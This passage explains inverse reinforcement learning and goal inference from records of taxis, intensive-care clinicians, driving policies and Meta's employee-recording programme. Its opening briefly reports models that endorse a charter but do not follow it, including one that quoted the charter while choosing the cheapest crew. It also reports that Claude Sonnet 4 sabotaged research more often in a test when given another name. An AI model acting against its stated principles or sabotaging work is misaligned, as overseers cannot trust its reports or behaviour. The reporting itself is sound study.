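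Asking a model about its principles isn't enough to tell what guides its behaviour. The charter models that followed the charter 90% and 13% of the time described and endorsed it about equally often in conversation. Google DeepMind saw a similar gap while training Gemini 3 Flash, whose early versions could list the traits in their training documents but did not reliably show them. In another experiment by Baines and colleagues, a model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

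A model's behaviour can also depend on details that are irrelevant to the principle it was meant to learn. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a research sabotage test when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in the test a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model's safety training had become tied to the character called Claude, and that under another name it reverted to behaving like the AIs in stories from its training data.

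## Records of professionals at work

Taxi GPS logs, hospital charts, recordings from cars and logs of office computers are by-products of ordinary work. A taxi driver is trying to get a passenger to the airport, not to teach anyone which roads are best. These records contain far more expert behaviour than a laboratory could collect, in situations where mistakes have real consequences. But researchers can't directly check the goals they infer, and the professional may have acted on much more than the instruments recorded.

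### Taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues developed their maximum-entropy model of whole paths to explain the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxis. The GPS logs covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving over twelve weeks. The researchers matched the logs to a map with over 300,000 road segments and described each route by its road types, speeds, lane counts and turns. The weights on these features represented the drivers' preferences.

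They then gave the model the start and end points of trips it had not trained on. Its most likely route overlapped with the driver's for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for the route with the shortest expected time. It matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the shortest-time route. Most of the overlap therefore comes from the road network and the drivers' wish to arrive soon, and the learned preferences add about seven percentage points.

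Those preferences may not all be the driver's. A passenger can ask for a particular route, and a metered fare gives the driver a reason to take a longer one. If roadworks closed a main road for several weeks of the study, the detours could appear in the model as a preference for side streets. The weights could still predict routes well in each case, at least until the roadworks ended.

The model's estimates of a taxi's destination are easier to check, because the log records where the taxi stopped. But this doesn't test whether the model is right about how the driver weighed time against difficult turns.

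Rawat and Rust say the much larger Google Maps model reveals how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Data from more trips make the estimated weights more precise, but a weight may still be attributed to the wrong factor. If hilly streets also tend to be narrow, and the data do not include width, a dislike of narrow streets will look like a dislike of hills.

### Treatments that look like mistakes

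Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on hospital records to look for intensive care clinicians' implicit aims in treating sepsis and low blood pressure, and in managing ventilators and sedation. Good decisions can look bad when the records leave out something the clinicians knew, and Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred aims may then be misleading.

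In one example, doctors choose between two treatments according to a patient's blood pressure. Patients with low pressure, a quarter of the total, get treatment A, and the rest get treatment B. If the dataset doesn't include blood pressure, a noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$ will infer that B is worth $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ points more than A and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. A system that pursues the inferred goal without the supposed errors will give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

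Another explanation is that every choice was right and the reason is missing. Benac and colleagues say that which explanation to prefer depends on whether one places more trust in the data or in the doctors. They trust the doctors, and ask how much missing information it would take to make all the decisions look sensible. Their method, MP-IRL, doesn't try to recover the information itself. It works as follows:

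1. Fit one reward function to all the patients, using only the recorded information.
2. Fix that reward function, and place a set of reference points among the recorded patient states.
3. For each patient's stay, allow each treatment to gain or lose value near each reference point. Choose these adjustments so that the clinicians' decisions become likely, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small.
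4. Add up the sizes of the adjustments for each stay, and average over all the stays.

The reward for stay $n$ is therefore

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_k \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a},$$

where $\bar r$ is the shared reward, $x$ the recorded state, $a$ the treatment, $\mu_k$ a reference point and $z_{n,k,a}$ the adjustment. The function $\kappa$ is 1 at the reference point and falls off with distance, to 0.61 at one unit of a chosen width and 0.14 at two. If a clinician gave one patient fluids when the shared reward favoured a drug, the method can raise the value of fluids for that patient, mainly in similar states.

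An adjustment counts once per stay, even if it explains twenty decisions. This suits information that holds throughout a stay, such as a chronic illness missing from the records. If the equation multiplied $z$ by a freely chosen weight, the method could make $z$ arbitrarily small by increasing the weight, and the total would be meaningless.

Benac and colleagues first tested the method in simulations where they knew what information was missing. In one, a figure reached a central area and turned left or right according to a hidden signal. Ordinary IRL correctly predicted 67.9% of the actions in that area, and MP-IRL predicted 99.6%. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden signal controlled one turn, 1.1 when one signal controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two independent signals controlled two turns. The adjustment tracked the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions.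 In a simulation of cancer treatment, it grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

The hospital data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a medical centre in Boston. Benac and colleagues selected 1,684 intensive-care stays by adults with dangerously low blood pressure. At each hourly step, the clinicians gave fluids, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), both or neither. The full records contained 14 clinical measurements and the time. The table shows how often each method's choice matched the clinicians':

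| Information given to the method | Ordinary IRL | MP-IRL | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding measurements with little relevance to treatment hardly changed the adjustment, while adding the relevant ones more than halved it, as should happen if the adjustment measures missing information. The adjustment was still sizeable with the full records, and Benac and colleagues suggest that bedside assessments and details of the patient's circumstances may account for some of it.

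The rise from 63% to 89% is much weaker evidence. The average stay has about 59 recorded steps, while the method can make 120 adjustments for it (30 reference points times four treatments). The penalty keeps many of these near zero, but the method still fits them to the same decisions it then explains. A close match would be unsurprising even if the clinicians had known nothing beyond the records.

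The adjustments could also arise because one doctor prefers fluids and another prefers vasopressors, or because a tired doctor makes a series of poor choices. The method assumes that the clinicians chose well and shared one goal, so it counts all such differences as missing context. Data on which doctor made each decision could help distinguish these explanations. If each doctor's adjustments were similar across patients, preference or habit would be a better explanation than missing context.

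### Preferences and beliefs

Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from people's choices. In their standard model, a person always picks the best option, but the observer sees only part of what the person sees. According to Rawat and Rust, this is how economists reconcile a theory in which there is nearly always one best choice with data in which choices appear random. On this view, a low $\beta$ may reflect the observer's limited information rather than carelessness by the expert.

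An observer with all the information the expert had still can't observe what the expert believed would happen. Suppose a doctor decides against giving fluids whose benefit is worth 2 points. The doctor may think there is a 30% chance of a complication with a loss of 10 points, or a 10% chance of one with a loss of 30. The expected loss is 3 points either way, which is more than the benefit, so both beliefs explain the decision equally well.

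They lead to different decisions once the facts are clear. If the true chance is 10%, a doctor who puts the harm at 10 points should give the fluids, because the expected harm is 1 point. A doctor who puts it at 30 should still refuse. A system with accurate medical knowledge therefore can't infer what this doctor would want until it knows how much of the refusal came from a mistaken estimate.

A common solution is to assume that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. This assumption is more plausible for a complication that a doctor sees every week than for one that occurs once in a career. Researchers can also ask experts for their estimates at the time of the decision, or look for cases where the chances were public knowledge. Each of these adds information that the record of actions doesn't contain.

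### Teaching a car what drivers avoid

Competent drivers rarely crash, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get out of danger. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by Yiren Lu, Justin Fu and colleagues in a team led by the driverless-car company Waymo, addresses this by specifying part of the goal directly. The team trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. Part of the training rewarded it for doing what the human driver had done, and part used reinforcement learning in simulation to penalize it for colliding or leaving the road.

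The researchers grouped the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone performed well in easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenes, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. The system learned the details of normal driving, such as how quickly to pull away, from the human data, but the engineers supplied the rule against hitting things. The experiment didn't test whether a system can infer that rule from drivers.

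*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by a team at Apple, goes further in this direction and describes a driving policy that learned without any human recordings. Copies of the policy drove among one another for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, under rewards the researchers had written. The policy set new records on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. So human demonstrations aren't essential for learning to drive safely in simulation, provided that someone can write down the important aims. They may be more useful for aims that are harder to write down, such as how long our driver should make four other cars wait for the sake of one cyclist.

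### Rules that experts break

Skilled drivers also break rules when there is no emergency. At a stop sign on an empty road, many slow to walking pace, look both ways and continue without stopping. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) reports that more than 95% of people roll through stop signs. A policy that copies these drivers will usually do the same. Scobee and Sastry's method could not infer a rule that drivers must stop, because some of the demonstrations would break it.

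In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could roll through some junctions at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla had built this in deliberately and removed it with a software update. It had to deal with the habit again when it later moved to a system that learned from videos of human driving. Isaacson reports that Tesla staff graded the videos, and that Musk told them to look for what a top-rated Uber driver would do.

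Selecting good examples can change what a system learns, but someone has to decide what counts as good. If only 5% of the recorded drivers stop completely, giving each of their recordings 19 times the usual weight makes stopping and rolling equally common in the training data. Choosing that weight requires a judgment, not found in the recordings, that the law matters more than the habit.

A driver who habitually rolls through empty junctions may never do so when a child is near the crossing. A learner would miss this limit on the habit if it treated every rolling stop as an error, and it would be badly wrong if it took rolling stops as evidence that the driver doesn't care about safety. To find the limit, it needs recordings of the same driver at busy and empty junctions, and sensors good enough to detect the child.

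When a car that learned from people breaks a traffic law, human habits may not be the cause. On 7 October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into such violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports involved cars driving through red lights or moving into lanes for oncoming traffic. Several concerned the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem.

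By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had received 62 complaints and identified 14 reports under its crash-reporting order. That day it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), seeking data on how the software interpreted signals, signs and lane markings, how it planned to respond, and any warnings it gave the driver. For crashes, NHTSA also requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. This information could help distinguish cases where the software misidentified a red light from those where it detected the light correctly but the car proceeded anyway.

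Neither document attributes the violations to imitation of human drivers. At least some of the cars at red lights had stopped completely before driving on, which doesn't much resemble a rolling stop. The investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA had yet to confirm many of the alleged incidents.

### Recording office staff

On 21 April 2026, news broke that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to collect training data for AI agents. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work applications and websites, and took occasional screenshots for context. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* describes internal documents that covered more than 200 applications and websites, with possible capture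 of emails, chat messages, browsing history, copied text and code changes.

Meta wanted examples of ordinary computer use. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, reports that Meta's models had trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Recordings are well suited to teaching these skills because the state is on the screen, the action is a click, and the next screen usually shows whether the click worked. A system can learn to open a menu with little information about the employee's aims.

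A model needs more information if it is to take over the employee's decisions. Suppose the office worker is preparing an offer for a customer, types a discount of 15%, deletes it, types 10% and sends the offer. The recording shows that the worker considered 15%, but not why the worker rejected it. The budget may have been too small, another customer may have received only 10%, or the manager may have shaken their head. If the worker also thought of offering a free trial but never typed it, the recording doesn't show that option.

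Roytburg also describes a reported OpenAI effort to have contractors upload presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs. Finished work like this leaves out even more. For example, the offer to the customer would show the 10% but not the 15% that came before it.

Protecting privacy can remove some of the remaining clues. DIGIT reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that models learn by watching "really smart people do things" and that Meta stripped out content as far as possible. According to a later memo described in heise's *After protests*, the system would summarise activities instead of recording the exact words people typed. If the summary of our worker's morning is "edited a discount and sent an offer", a learner can no longer tell what the discount was, let alone what it depended on.

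Employees had strong reasons to want such protection. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. Meta announced plans to cut about 10% of its workforce in the same week. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when someone asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that this was not possible on a work laptop. Staff also complained that the software drained their batteries and used a lot of data at home.

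More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme. In early June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions. People would be most likely to pause during sensitive tasks, so the recordings would contain few examples of how careful employees handle confidential information. A system trained on the recordings could draw the wrong conclusion from this gap, as with our driver and the grass verge.

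On 18 June, Meta found that staff across the company could access the data the programme had collected. Its first fix failed, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, and Meta suspended the programme a few days later. The company said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and the petition had passed 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said that participation would be optional if the recording resumed. It has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any models on them, so the programme provides no evidence of how much an agent can learn from such recordings.

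### Testing an inferred goal

Researchers usually test a learner by having it predict behaviour that was not in its training data. A score means little without a simple baseline, such as the fastest route for taxis or, for intensive care, a model that uses only the time.

The choice of which behaviour to hold back for testing also matters. If researchers pick trips at random, the test trips will resemble the training trips, and any goal that fits one set will probably fit the other. Our office worker, for example, leaves by door A in both. A harder test is to hold back a whole hospital, a group of drivers or the weeks after a road closed, where competing explanations may predict different behaviour.

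Researchers could test MP-IRL's adjustments in a similar way. Each adjustment applies to one stay, so the method has none for a new patient and must rely on the shared reward function. But researchers could fit the adjustments to the first day of a stay and use them to predict the second. The predictions should improve if the adjustments represent a lasting fact about the patient that the clinicians knew, but not if they mostly fit accidents of the first day.

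Some predictions are about conditions that have never been recorded. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. The researchers inferred people's preferences from their choices under those taxes, then calculated what would happen under different ones. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. The Danish car tax had changed too little for past data to fully test this conclusion, so a full test would require changing the taxes.

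Experts can also review the inferred goal. In a hospital, researchers could mix the hours in which MP-IRL needed its largest adjustments with ordinary hours, then ask clinicians to read the full notes without knowing which were which. If facts in the notes but missing from the dataset explained the treatment in the selected hours, the adjustments would have identified real gaps in the data. Clinicians could also judge invented cases that differ only in one respect, such as a patient's kidney function, to test whether that difference changes their choices as much as the inferred goal implies. However, experts may give tidy reasons for decisions they made by habit or misdescribe what they do, just as drivers who roll through stop signs might tell a researcher that they always stop.

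A trial in use tests the system's decisions rather than its account of the expert. It can begin without risk to anyone if the system only records what it would do while a professional stays in charge. Disagreements need careful interpretation, because the professional may have known something the system did not. If the system later takes control, researchers can directly measure what happens to patients or passengers, but rare failures take a long time to appear. A system that fails once in 100 cases still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. A trial also can't reveal a wrong goal unless it includes a case like the unlocked door B.
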